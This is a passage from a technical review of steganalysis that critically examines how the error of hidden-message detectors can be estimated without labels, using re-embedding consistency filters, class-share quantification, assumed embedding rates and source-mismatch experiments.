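As with balanced sets, the label counts give a minimum error rate whenever the class shares are known. If $S$ is the number of images labelled "stego", the error rate must be at least $|S/N - (1-p)|$. On a set known to contain only covers, every "stego" label is wrong, so this minimum is the exact error rate and the analyst doesn't need the flags. For UNIWARD on the BOWS2 set with two thirds covers, the detector labelled 661 of 750 images "stego", although only 250 were, so at least 411 labels (54.8%) were wrong. The corrected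 estimate of 45.2% is below that minimum, so it is impossible. The true error rate was 56.7%.

For analysts who do not know $p$, Megías and Lerch-Hostalot propose an interval between the corrected estimates for an all-stego set, $F_C/N$, and an all-cover set, $F_S/N$. The interval allows for every possible class share, but it can miss the true error rate because it ignores unflagged errors. For the 500 BOSS covers, it runs from 20.2% to 27.0%, while the true rate is 28.4%. In the 2019 one-class tests, it contained the true rate for all 12 all-stego sets but for only two of the 12 all-cover sets. It can also be too wide to be useful, as for the all-stego BOWS2 set, where it runs from 1.2% to 94.4%.

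### Estimating the class share from the unflagged images

Another option is to estimate $p$ from the test set. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot treat the labels of the unflagged images as reliable and use the share of those images labelled "cover" as the estimate $\hat p$ in the corrected formula.

In an experiment to test this, the analyst assumed the wrong embedding algorithm, which the paper calls "stego source mismatch". The detector and the re-embedding both used HILL at 0.4 bits per pixel, but the sender used UNIWARD at the same rate. All images came from BOSS, so there was no mismatch in the image source.

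| True share of covers | True error rate | Half-count estimate | Estimated share of covers | Estimate using that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.4% | 23.6% | 84.5% | 21.3% |
| 67% | 24.5% | 24.6% | 60.9% | 25.1% |
| 50% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 48.2% | 24.8% |
| 33% | 19.6% | 25.4% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| 0% | 15.0% | 26.4% | 7.6% | 13.7% |

The detector did no worse on the wrong algorithm. It missed 15% of the UNIWARD images, compared with 20.4% of the HILL images in the 2019 test. The two algorithms hide their changes in similar parts of an image, so this result is little evidence of how the detector would do with a less similar pair. On the balanced set, the half-count was 3.3 points too high, about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. Judging by the half-count, the detector did slightly worse on UNIWARD than on HILL, when it had actually done better.

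Using $\hat p$ reduced the estimate's average error over the five sets from 5.1 points to 3.0. Nearly all the improvement came from the two sets with the fewest covers. On the all-cover set, using $\hat p$ moved the estimate further from the truth. That set contains no UNIWARD images, and its counts are identical to those for the BOSS covers in 2019, so it adds no new evidence about the wrong algorithm.

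The method depends on most of the unflagged labels being right. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot therefore recommend it only when the half-count is "clearly below 0.5 (possibly below 0.25)". In their experiment, two of the five half-counts are below 0.25, and the other three are close to it.

BOWS2 shows why some such condition is necessary. On its 500 covers, the filters left 105 images unflagged, and the HILL detector had labelled only 16 of them "cover". The estimated share of covers is therefore 15%, when the true share is 100%, and the estimated error is 17.3%, when the true error is 89.2%. The method also makes the estimate much worse on the balanced BOWS2 set, which the half-count had handled well. The estimated share of covers there is 13%, and the error estimate drops from 43.65% to 14.9%, against a true rate of 45.3%. In both cases the estimate makes a failing detector look fairly good,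 which is especially dangerous in a warning system.

The condition would have excluded both of these cases, but meeting it does not make the method more accurate than the half-count. In the 2019 tables, 18 of the unbalanced tests have a half-count below 0.25. In those tests, the half-count was off by an average of 3.3 points, and the estimate using $\hat p$ would have been off by 4.0. For LSB matching on the BOWS2 covers, the half-count was 8.4%, far below the threshold, and the estimate using $\hat p$ would have been 9.4%, but the true error rate was 21%. Unflagged errors can cause a low half-count, so a low half-count does not guarantee that the unflagged labels are reliable.

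### Established methods for estimating class shares

Quantification is the research field concerned with estimating class shares in unlabelled data. Epidemiologists, for example, may want to know how many people have a disease without needing to know which ones. The simplest method runs a classifier and counts its labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that this count inherits the classifier's bias. A classifier that produces more false positives than false negatives will overestimate the positive class. The estimate $\hat p$ is such a count, restricted to the unflagged images.

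The "adjusted count" removes the bias using error rates measured on labelled images. Let $s$ be the share of test images that the detector labels "stego". It consists of the covers that the detector gets wrong and the stego images that it gets right:

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p = \frac{s-a}{1-a-b}.$$

The analyst measures $a$ and $b$ on labelled images from the training source and $s$ on the test set. This works if the training and test data differ only in their proportions of cover and stego images, which researchers call prior probability shift or label shift. González and colleagues cite a proof by Dirk Tasche that, under this shift, the method's error goes to zero as the sample grows.

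A more refined method uses expectation-maximisation. It updates the classifier's probability for each input using the current class shares, then averages those probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. The classifier's probabilities must be well calibrated on the training data, meaning that about 80% of the inputs given a probability of 0.8 for a class belong to it.

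González and colleagues compared six methods for estimating the share of Amazon reviews that are positive. When the training and test shares were equal, the plain count was off by an average of 3.5 percentage points, the adjusted count by 2.6 and expectation-maximisation by 1.4. When the shares differed by 50 points, these errors were about 17, about 9 and under 3 points. They also simulated other kinds of change in the data and found that no method was robust to all of them.

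If $a$ and $b$ carry over to the test set, an analyst who knows $p$ can calculate the error rate as $pa + (1-p)b$, without re-embedding. The LEAP method relies on the same assumption. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes LEAP as first estimating the class shares and then solving linear equations for the whole table of true and predicted classes.

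The HILL experiments can illustrate this in steganalysis. The larger run on BOSS gives $a = 25.6\%$ and $b = 24.7\%$. Its detector was trained on 5,000 images instead of 9,500, but these rates can serve as a rough substitute for ones measured on labelled images. For the 500 BOSS covers in the smaller run, $s$ is 28.4%, and the adjusted count puts the share of covers at 94%, closer to the truth than the 84.5% from unflagged images. The resulting error estimate of 25.5% is closer to the true 28.4% than the half-count or either corrected estimate, although $a$ and $b$ are so similar here that any class share would have given about the same figure.

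The same calculation fails on the 500 BOWS2 covers. The detector labels 89.2% of them "stego", and the formula gives a stego share of 128%. Capping the share at 100% would imply that a set of covers contains only stego images, and would give an estimated error rate of 25%. The analyst can at least tell from an impossible share that the training error rates no longer apply, but a wrong share can also fall below 100%. On the balanced ALASKA set, the formula gives 93%, while the true share is 50%.

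Even with error rates measured on the right source, a failing detector's labels provide little information about the class shares. On ALASKA, the HILL detector labels 73.8% of stego images and 70.0% of covers as stego. The denominator $1-a-b$ is the difference between these rates, 0.038, so the formula multiplies any random variation in $s$ by about 26. With 1,000 images, the estimated class share would have a standard error of about 37 percentage points. González and colleagues saw the same instability in their tests, where the denominator was below 0.05 in 46 of the adjusted count's 100 worst results.

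Every method of this kind assumes that something stays the same between the training and test data, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) examines several such assumptions. The best-known alternative to prior probability shift is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but a given input still has the same probability of belonging to each class. The adjusted count simplifies each input to a single label. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) finds that simplifying inputs is generally not viable under covariate shift, because the simplified inputs may no longer have the same class probabilities in both sets.

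Source mismatch can break both assumptions. In the example with the invented feature, covers from the new camera differ in value from the training covers, and a value of 14 now indicates a cover instead of a stego image. If the class shares are also unknown, nothing about the distribution of that feature has to stay the same. González and colleagues call a problem in which none of these distributions stays fixed "essentially unlearnable". After re-embedding, the analyst also knows that every image has moved up by one class, but the BOWS2 results show that the two filters do not extract enough from this fact to determine the class shares.

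Moreo proves that a perfect method for estimating class shares would also give a perfect estimate of accuracy. The analyst would apply it separately to the images labelled "cover" and those labelled "stego". The detector's errors are the stego images in the first group and the covers in the second, and the method would give their shares. The reverse also holds, since a perfect accuracy estimate for each group would reveal the class shares. Estimating $p$ first to make the error estimate reliable is therefore, in general, as hard as the original problem.

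A few labels can make the task much easier. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples with the scores of several classifiers, and estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average. The method also learns the class shares, but the experiments drew the labelled and unlabelled examples from the same distribution. A steganalyst cannot label the suspect images, but with some known covers from the same camera and processing, the analyst could embed messages in copies of them and measure $a$ and $b$ directly, leaving only the class share to estimate.

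## When the embedding rate is guessed wrongly

To re-embed the test images, an analyst has to choose an embedding rate, and only the sender knows the right one. A wrong choice can change the half-count estimate far more than it changes the detector's true error rate. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías showed this in 2019 on a balanced set of 1,000 BOSS images, whose stego images held HILL messages at 0.40 bits per pixel. They ran the whole procedure five times, each time assuming a different rate:

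| Assumed rate | Covers labelled "stego" | Stego images labelled "cover" | True error rate | Half-count estimate | Flagged, labelled "cover" | Flagged, labelled "stego" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 203 | 82 | 28.5% | 42.0% | 261 | 579 |
| 0.30 | 158 | 87 | 24.5% | 34.7% | 242 | 452 |
| 0.40 (correct) | 142 | 102 | 24.4% | 24.1% | 197 | 285 |
| 0.50 | 108 | 156 | 26.4% | 18.8% | 209 | 167 |
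| 0.60 | 94 | 188 | 28.2% | 18.0% | 229 | 131 |

The true error rate stays within about 4 points, while the estimate falls by more than half. At the four wrong rates, the estimate is off by 7.6 to 13.5 points, more than five times the standard error in each case. The true error rate changes little because a detector trained on longer messages mistakes fewer covers for stego images but misses more stego images, and these changes offset each other.

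An analyst who tried all five rates and kept the one with the lowest estimated error rate would choose 0.60, but the detector trained at that rate has the second-highest true error rate of the five.

### How a wrong rate changes the flags

For the invented feature from earlier sections, covers have values near 10 and a message at the true rate adds 4, so stego images have values near 14. This shift is roughly proportional to the embedding rate.

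If the analyst assumes half the true rate, the stego images in the training set are near 12 and the double-stego images near 14, so the boundaries are at 11 and 13. The primary classifier correctly labels a test image at 14 "stego", but the secondary classifier labels it "double-stego", so the image fails the Type 2 filter. Covers at 10 pass both filters. On a balanced set without noise, the filters would flag every stego image and no covers, and the estimated error would be 25% even though the detector makes no mistakes.

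Counting altered pixels gives the same result. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías calculated in 2016 that two LSB matching messages at 0.10 bits per pixel leave about 9.5% of pixels off by 1 and a few off by 2, whereas one message at 0.20 leaves 10% off by 1. A secondary classifier trained at 0.10 will therefore have great difficulty telling a stego image at 0.20 from a double-stego image.

If the analyst assumes one and a half times the true rate, the training images are near 10, 16 and 22, and the boundaries are at 13 and 19. A stego image with a value of 12.5 is now labelled "cover", although a detector trained at the right rate would recognise it. If re-embedding adds 6, the new value is 18.5, the secondary classifier labels it "stego", and the error goes unflagged. If re-embedding adds 7, the new value is 19.5, the secondary classifier labels it "double-stego", and the Type 1 filter flags the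 image. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot describe this second outcome, and expect it to produce more flagged images labelled "cover" than "stego" when the assumed rate is too high.

Assuming too high a rate also removes flags. For example, the Type 2 filter flags a stego image with a value of 17 at the correct rate, where the secondary boundary is 16, but not when the higher assumed rate moves the boundary to 19.

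The 2019 counts fit this account. When the assumed rate was 0.20, the primary classifier correctly labelled 418 stego images, and the filters flagged 412 of them. At 0.60, the filters flagged only 70 of the 312 correctly labelled stego images. The number of missed stego images they flagged rose from 62 at the right rate to 130 at 0.60. The "cover" flags outnumber the "stego" flags at 0.60 mainly because the number of "stego" flags fell so much.

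Assuming the wrong rate also changes how many covers the filters flag, even though covers contain no message. The filters flagged 352 of the 500 covers at an assumed rate of 0.20, 236 at 0.40 and 160 at 0.60. Short messages are hard to detect, so classifiers trained on them give inconsistent predictions more often on any image. The estimate therefore depends partly on how hard messages are to detect at the assumed rate, whatever rate the sender used. When the stego images actually had a rate of 0.20, the estimate was 35.45%. The remaining rise to 42.0% comes from stego images with longer messages than those the classifiers were trained on.

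At 0.60, the classifier was wrong on 191 of the 360 flagged images, or 53%. This is much closer to guessing than the 34% at the right rate, yet the estimate was much worse. The filters missed 91 errors, and the flagged images that the classifier got right no longer outnumbered those it got wrong, so they could not make up for the missed errors.

### Finding the rate from the flags

Megías and Lerch-Hostalot turned this imbalance between the flags into an algorithm for finding the rate:

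1. Choose a high embedding rate.
2. Train both classifiers at that rate, re-embed the test images, and apply the filters.
3. If more flagged images have the label "cover" than "stego", lower the rate and repeat step 2. Otherwise, return the current rate.

The search has to start high because it stops at the first rate that passes. If it started below the true rate, it would probably stop there.

They tested the algorithm on BOSS images, with LSB matching at a true rate of 0.20 and HILL at 0.40. For each embedding algorithm they used four test sets: two thirds, one half, one third and no covers. This is the balanced set for LSB matching:

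| Assumed rate | True error rate | Half-count estimate | Flagged, labelled "cover" | Flagged, labelled "stego" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 16.2% | 8.9% | 157 | 20 | Lower the rate |
| 0.30 | 8.0% | 4.6% | 73 | 19 | Lower the rate |
| 0.25 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 47 | 30 | Lower the rate |
| 0.20 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 41 | 49 | Stop |
| 0.15 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 47 | 124 | Not reached |
| 0.10 | 5.6% | 27.2% | 56 | 487 | Not reached |

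The algorithm returns the correct rate, and at that rate the estimated error is also close to the true error. The last row resembles the noise-free example, with an estimated error near 25% for a detector that makes few mistakes.

However, the decision to stop depends on a difference of 8 images, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 9.5. Another sample of 1,000 images could easily have sent the search on to 0.15. This is a weakness of the rule itself. In the invented example, if the values scatter symmetrically around each average, the two kinds of flag are equally common at the right rate, so the algorithm makes its most important decision where the expected difference is zero. It works only if real classifiers produce somewhat more "stego" flags at the right rate.

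Megías and Lerch-Hostalot report two wrong guesses in the eight test sets. For LSB matching with two thirds covers, the counts at the correct rate were 39 "cover" and 33 "stego", so the search continued to 0.15. This did little harm, as the true error rate was 5.6% at both rates and the estimate rose from 4.8% to 7.5%. For HILL with one third covers, the counts at 0.60 were 131 "cover" and 133 "stego", so the algorithm stopped at once. Compared with the correct rate, stopping there raised the true error rate from 23.2% to 31.7% but lowered the estimate from 24.2% to 17.6%.

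The algorithm may also have failed on a third set, the HILL set with only stego images. At 0.60, the published table gives 183 flagged images for this set but splits them into 84 labelled "cover" and 0 labelled "stego". The half-count in the same row, 18.3%, also corresponds to 183 flagged images. If the missing 99 were labelled "stego", the algorithm stops at 0.60, where the true error rate is 37.6%, and finds the right embedding rate in five of the eight sets. Even if the zero is correct, the search gets past 0.50 by only one image, with counts of 95 and 94.

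The HILL results also vary between runs. On the balanced set, the true error rates in 2022 match those from 2019 at all five assumed embedding rates, so both runs probably used the same primary classifiers. But at an assumed rate of 0.60, the "cover" flags outnumbered the "stego" flags by 98 in 2019 and by only 23 in 2022. At 0.50, the margin fell from 42 to 7.

The class shares matter as well. The balanced LSB matching set appears to contain the same 500 stego images as the all-stego set, so subtracting one row from the other gives the flags for the covers alone. At the correct rate, 33 flagged covers have the label "cover" and 17 have the label "stego". For the stego images, the counts are 8 and 32. If $p$ is the share of covers, the algorithm should stop at the correct rate only when

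$$16p \le 24(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le 0.6.$$

This explains the failure when two thirds of the images are covers. If 90% are covers, the same calculation at the lower rates suggests that the algorithm would stop at 0.10, half the true rate. If all of them are covers, it would never stop, because "cover" flags are more common at all six rates. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot leave out that case because there is no true rate to find, but an analyst may not know whether any of the suspect images contain a message.

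An earlier method, which Lerch-Hostalot and Megías proposed in 2016 for their unsupervised detector, compares distances instead of counting flags. The detector classifies both the test images and their re-embedded versions. If the assumed rate is right, re-embedded covers should resemble the test set's stego images. The score is the distance between the average features of these two groups, divided by the distance between the test set's covers and stego images. The analyst tries several rates and picks the one with the lowest score.

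The tests used 200 BOSS images, half of them covers, and six candidate rates from 0.10 to 0.60. The method found the true rate for LSB matching and for two adaptive algorithms, HUGO and WOW. The margin was wide for LSB matching, with a score of 0.04 at the true rate and 0.25 at the next best, but narrow for WOW, with scores of 0.40 and 0.45. The true rate was 0.40 in all three tests, so they do not show whether the method works for shorter messages.

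### Wrong rate or unfamiliar source?

Source mismatch also makes the two counts unequal. In the BOWS2 test by Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, the counts were 44 "cover" and 829 "stego", although the assumed rate was correct. An analyst who knew only these counts might conclude that the assumed rate was too low.

Other sources produce the opposite imbalance. For UED at JPEG quality 95, a detector trained on BOSS and tested on ALASKA gave 675 "cover" flags and 154 "stego" flags. For HILL, a detector trained on ALASKA and tested on BOWS2 gave 439 "cover" flags and 307 "stego" flags. The algorithm would lower the embedding rate in both cases, although the rate was already correct. Across the 36 balanced tests with mismatched sources in the 2019 tables, "cover" flags were more common in 10 and "stego" flags in 26.

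So we cannot use the sign of the difference to distinguish the two causes. In the invented example, the camera that adds 4 to every value produces "stego" flags, just as messages longer than expected would. A camera that subtracts 4 moves the covers to 6. Re-embedding raises them only to 10, which the primary classifier still labels "cover", so the filters produce "cover" flags, just as they would if the guessed rate were too high.

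The sign can mislead even when the rate is correct and the sources match. In the 2019 tests with matched sources and balanced classes, "stego" flags were more common in all 11 tests with pixel algorithms, but "cover" flags were more common in four of the 10 JPEG tests. The rate-finding algorithm would have rejected the correct rate in those four. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot tested it only on pixel algorithms, and only with detectors trained on the same collection as the test images.

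Comparing the counts over a range of rates might reveal more than the sign at one rate, but neither paper tests this on a mismatched source.

### Choosing the size of a transformation

The half-count works only if the transformation moves inputs in the same direction as the difference between the classes, and by about the same amount. If it moves them too little, the secondary classifier's boundary falls among ordinary members of the second class, and the filters flag correct predictions. If it moves them too far, the filters become easy to satisfy.

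An extreme case shows why the second mistake is more dangerous. In the invented example, suppose the assumed message adds 20 instead of 4, so the boundaries are at 20 and 40. The primary classifier labels both the covers, at 10, and the stego images, at 14, as "cover". Re-embedding moves them to 30 and 34, and the secondary classifier labels both as "stego". Every prediction is consistent, so the estimated error is 0%, but the detector misses every stego image and its true error on a balanced set is 50%. A low count of inconsistencies is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the analyst has other reasons to believe that the transformation is the right size.

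Training on many embedding rates avoids the need to choose one. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot think an unknown message length may be less of a problem than an unfamiliar image source or embedding algorithm, because it is easy to make training images with messages of many lengths. The benefit is clearer for the detector than for the error estimate, which was still far too high in their EfficientNet experiment with mixed rates.

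## Rejecting single images or whole sources

The half-count uses only the number of flagged images, but an analyst could also decline to classify each flagged image. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías recommended this in 2019, though they left a proper study of single images to future work. In 2022, Megías and Lerch-Hostalot gave flagged images a third label, "inconsistent", and wrote that leaving them unclassified increases accuracy. It often does, but in some cases in the 2019 tables it makes accuracy much worse.

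Rejecting flagged images lowers the error rate only if the classifier is wrong more often on those images than on the whole set. The half-count doesn't require this. It is accurate if there are about two flagged images for every error, whichever images are flagged. If the filters in the basic HILL experiment had flagged 482 images at random, the estimate would still have been 24.1%, but rejecting those images would have left the error rate at about 24.4%.

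### Dropping the flagged images

These tests all have balanced classes and 1,000 images:

| Test | Half-count estimate | Error rate, all images | Error rate, unflagged images | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL, BOSS to BOSS | 24.1% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 482 |
| HILL, BOSS to BOWS2 | 43.65% | 45.3% | 70.9% | 873 |
| HILL with SRNet, BOSS to BOWS2 | 28.55% | 26.0% | 12.35% | 571 |
| J-UNIWARD at JPEG quality 75, BOSS to BOSS | 9.1% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 182 |
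| HILL, BOSS to BOSS, assumed rate 0.60 | 18.0% | 28.2% | 14.2% | 360 |
| HILL and UNIWARD mixed, EfficientNet | 14.7% | 10.0% | 4.8% | 294 |

The estimate is within 3 points of the true error rate in the first four tests, but rejection helps in only two of them. Rejection halves the error rate in the last two tests, even though the estimate is poor there.

On BOWS2, the HILL detector was wrong on 42% of the flagged images and 71% of the unflagged ones. In the larger run, rejecting 8,852 of 10,000 images also raised the error rate, from 43.3% to 64.3%. The likely reason is the shift described earlier, which lets misclassified covers pass the filters while correctly labelled stego images get flagged. Of the 110 unflagged images that the detector labelled "stego", 89 (81%) were covers, so passing the filters did not make those labels reliable.

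The J-UNIWARD test shows that rejection can also fail without any mismatch. The detector misclassified 15 of the 182 flagged images, or 8.2%, the same as its error rate on the whole set. Rejecting those images would discard 167 correct labels without improving accuracy.

An analyst can take a high half-count as a warning not to trust the unflagged images, but it does not estimate their error rate, because its derivation assumes that they contain no errors. The 2019 paper has 31 balanced tests with pixel algorithms and the correct embedding rate. Rejection lowered the error rate in all 10 tests where the half-count was below 30%, but raised it in six of the other 21. This suggests checking the whole set first, and using flags on single images only if the detector seems to work on that source.

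### Flags and low confidence

The usual method rejects the images on which the classifier is least confident. A fair comparison would reject the same number of images by confidence and by flags, then measure the error rate on the rest in each case. Neither the 2019 experiments nor later ones by the same researchers made this comparison, so they do not show whether flags are worth the extra work.

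The two methods can pick out very different images. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the filters flag all images with values below 8 or above 16. These images are furthest from the primary classifier's boundary at 12, so the classifier is most confident about them and usually right. Rejecting them raises the error rate from 25% to 32%, while rejecting the same number of images closest to the boundary would lower it to 19%.

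Real messages move images unevenly, so real filters also flag images near the boundary. This may be why rejecting images by their flags usually helps in practice. Confidence is a poor guide for images from unfamiliar sources.

### A batch with mixed embedding rates

A real batch of suspect images may contain messages of different lengths. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot tested this case with 250 BOSS images. Half were covers and half were stego images made with HILL, 25 at each of five rates from 0.2 to 0.6 bits per pixel. The analyst knows the algorithm and the range of rates, but not any image's rate.

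They compared three methods. The first is a standard detector trained at a rate of 0.3. The second adds the consistency filters at the same rate and rejects flagged images. The third is a voting algorithm, which runs the whole procedure at all five rates and so needs 20 classifications per image. At each rate, the outcome for an image is "cover", "stego", a Type 1 inconsistency or a Type 2 inconsistency. The algorithm then works as follows:

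1. Arrange the five outcomes from the highest assumed rate to the lowest.
2. If fewer than two of them are something other than a Type 2 inconsistency, leave the image unclassified.
3. Otherwise, check whether the outcomes move from "cover" or inconsistent at high rates to "stego" or inconsistent at low rates. If they do, and at least one is "stego", label the image "stego".
4. If there is no such pattern, take a vote between the "cover" and "stego" outcomes. If the vote is tied, leave the image unclassified.

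The third step uses the effects of assuming the wrong rate, described in the previous section. For example, a stego image with a true rate of 0.4 might look like a cover at an assumed rate of 0.6 and give a Type 1 inconsistency at 0.5. It might be recognisable as stego at 0.4 and 0.3, but look like a double-stego image at 0.2, which gives a Type 2 inconsistency. The algorithm would label this image "stego".

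| Method | Right | Wrong | Unclassified | Accuracy on classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 175 | 75 | 0 | 70.0% |
| Rejecting flagged images | 72 | 24 | 154 | 75.0% |
| Voting algorithm | 134 | 47 | 69 | 74.0% |

(The paper gives the second accuracy as 0.760, but its own counts come to 0.750.)

The flags do little to separate good labels from bad ones here. The detector was right on 75% of the images the filters kept and 67% of those they rejected. With so few images, chance could easily produce this difference. The half-count, however, would have been 30.8%, close to the true error rate of 30.0%.

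The assumed rate of 0.3 is part of the problem. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot describe it as the centre of the range, but the centre is 0.4. The filters flagged 43 of the 50 stego images at rates of 0.5 and 0.6, whose messages were much longer than assumed. However, the detector had labelled 40 of those 43 correctly.

Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong label does. Rejecting flagged images gave 51 fewer wrong labels and 103 fewer right ones than the standard detector, a loss of about two right labels for each wrong one removed. Rejecting images at random would have lost about 2.3, so the flags were only slightly better than chance. The voting algorithm did better, losing about 1.5, with 28 fewer wrong labels and 41 fewer right ones than the standard detector.

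It is weak on covers, labelling 28 of the 82 it classified (34%) as "stego", compared with 36% for the standard detector. The third step may be partly responsible, because an image with four "cover" outcomes followed by one "stego" at the lowest rate is labelled "stego". The test also omits an obvious comparison with a single detector trained on all five rates, although the same paper trains EfficientNet on mixed rates in another experiment.

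### Judging people instead of images

In 2023, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías moved the decision from single images to people, asking whether a person who shares a collection of images has hidden messages in any of them. They label the person "innocent" or "guilty", or treat the case as undecidable because of source mismatch. They assume that each person has enough images, that these all come from one source, and that any embedding algorithm the person used is on the analyst's list.

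The list has four algorithms for pixels (HILL, UNIWARD, LSB matching and SteganoGAN, which uses a neural network to hide messages) and four for JPEG files (J-UNIWARD, nsF5, Steghide and Outguess). The analyst trains a primary and a secondary EfficientNet for each algorithm, using messages of random lengths. For each person, the analyst then uses every pair of networks to compute the share of that person's images that the primary network labels "stego" and the primary network's estimated accuracy, which is one minus the half-count.

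Another classifier takes these eight numbers for pixel images, or the corresponding eight for JPEG files, and calculates the probability that the person is innocent and the probability that they used each algorithm. It is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The most probable answer becomes the provisional verdict.

The analyst also uses the estimated accuracy to check that verdict. If the verdict is that the person used HILL, the analyst uses the estimate for HILL. If the verdict is "innocent", the analyst averages the estimates for all four algorithms. If the result is below 0.7, the analyst withdraws the verdict and calls the case undecidable. For a guilty verdict, this happens when the filters flag more than 60% of the images, so seven flags are enough for a person with ten images.

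An innocent person's collection contains only covers, but this imbalance matters less here because the method only has to determine whether the detector works on that person's source.

Lerch-Hostalot and Megías simulated 10,000 people for training and 4,000 for testing, separately for pixel images and JPEG files. Each person had 10 to 50 images, and 10% to 100% of a guilty person's images contained hidden messages. The training images came from the second ALASKA contest. The test images came from the same collection or from four others: BOSS, a camera-identification contest, a set of general photographs and a set of faces. People whose images came from those four count as mismatched. The baseline method uses only the shares of images labelled "stego", without the estimated accuracies, and has to judge everyone.

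| Mismatched people | Baseline accuracy, pixels | New method's accuracy, pixels | Undecidable, pixels | Baseline accuracy, JPEG | New method's accuracy, JPEG | Undecidable, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 99% | 18.75% |
| Half | 75% | 98% | 42.35% | 78% | 94% | 43.3% |
| All | 50% | 84% | 84.5% | 56% | 81% | 66.85% |

The claimed accuracy above 80% applies only to the people the method judges. Among 1,000 mismatched people with pixel images, it would judge 155, get about 130 right and leave 845 undecided. With JPEG files, it would judge about 330 and get about 270 right. The figures for mixed groups add little evidence because they almost exactly match what combining the first and last rows would give. The 98% accuracy with half the people mismatched mainly reflects the matched people, who are easy to judge.

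The method makes no prediction for most of the people on whom the baseline performs at or near chance, as a warning system should. But with JPEG files it also rejects almost a fifth of the matched people, whom the baseline classifies without error.

The results are also sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.65 for mismatched people with pixel images reduces the undecidable share from about 84% to 75%, but accuracy falls from 84% to 62%. By these figures, only about a quarter of the additional verdicts are correct, which is worse than guessing. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías say the threshold needs tuning, but an analyst has no labelled examples from an unfamiliar source to tune it on.

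The comparison with the baseline is uneven because only the method with consistency filters can leave cases undecided. The baseline produces a probability for each verdict, so it could also have left out its least confident ones. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the filters and how much from leaving hard cases undecided.

### Adapting the detector instead

Source mismatch was still a serious problem in 2026. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar data and found them much worse on unseen image collections. Mismatch also affects video detectors. In *H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026), the accuracy of two earlier detectors fluctuated with message length and compression when the training and test videos differed in both resolution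 and embedding algorithm.

Abecidan and colleagues respond to mismatch by changing the detector's training data instead of rejecting the source. Their method imitates the unknown processing by adjusting a small image filter until the noise in the filtered training images matches the noise in the suspect images. It compares noise only in patches that the embedding algorithm is unlikely to alter, so that hidden messages don't distort the comparison. It then trains a new detector on the filtered images.

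This makes the method much less sensitive to class shares than the half-count. Abecidan and colleagues tried it on images from three Flickr users, with unlabelled sets that contained only covers, only stego images or a mixture. For each user, the excess error due to mismatch varied by no more than 3 points between the three sets.

They also tested an older approach, which assigns each suspect image to the most similar of eight ready-made sources and uses the detector trained on that source. This removed all the excess error for a user with a Nikon camera, but left 27 points for a Sony and 35 for a Canon. An analyst could run the half-count on each available detector to see which works on a new source, although Abecidan and colleagues did not try this.

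Their method needs a larger collection than the 2023 study does. It also assumes that all the images went through the same processing. For a mixed collection, they suggest grouping the images by the traces that processing leaves in their noise, then adapting a detector to each group.

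## Inconsistency under blurring, rotation and other ordinary transformations

Re-embedding moves every image up by exactly one class, and few other fields have a transformation like it. For example, no standard edit turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. But many edits, such as flipping a photograph, cropping its edges or blurring it slightly, leave the class unchanged, so a classifier should give the same label before and after.

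This makes the check much simpler. The analyst needs only the original classifier, and an inconsistency is any prediction that changes. Write $h(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an input $x$, and $T$ for the transformation. On $N$ unlabelled inputs, the changed-prediction rate is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(T(x_i)) \neq h(x_i)\bigr],$$

where each term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they are the same.

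The simpler check, which uses transformations such as a flip or a blur, is also easier to pass. A classifier that always gives the same label has $C = 0$ under these transformations because its predictions never change, but the consistency filters flag every image after re-embedding.

Whether a transformation preserves the class depends on the task. In digit recognition, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. In steganalysis, flipping an image only rearranges its pixels, so the traces of an embedded message survive. Blurring would smooth away many of the ±1 changes that distinguish a stego image from a cover.

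### Why half the rate need not equal the error

If a classifier labels an input and its transformed copy differently, at least one label is wrong, because the true class is the same for both. As with the Type 1 filter, half the inconsistency rate $C$ is therefore at most the average of two error rates, here the rate $e$ on the originals and the rate on the transformed copies. A gentle transformation barely changes the error rate, so $C/2$ is at most about $e$. It can be far below $e$, because $C$ excludes inputs that get the same wrong label both times.

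For example, suppose a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Brightening the photographs slightly corrects 10 of the errors and creates 10 new ones, so 20 predictions change, or 2%. Halving that rate gives an estimated error rate of 1%, but the true error rate is 20%.

Now suppose the analyst blurs the photographs so heavily that the classifier labels them all "cat". All 500 "dog" predictions change, so the estimate, which is half the rate of changed predictions, is 25%. A perfect classifier would get the same estimate if half the photographs showed dogs, even though every prediction that changed had been right. Some intermediate blur might give the correct 20% for the first classifier, but the analyst would need labels to find it. Neither a blur nor a flip guarantees that $d$ is twice $g$ in the ratio $g/d$ from the discussion of hard samples.

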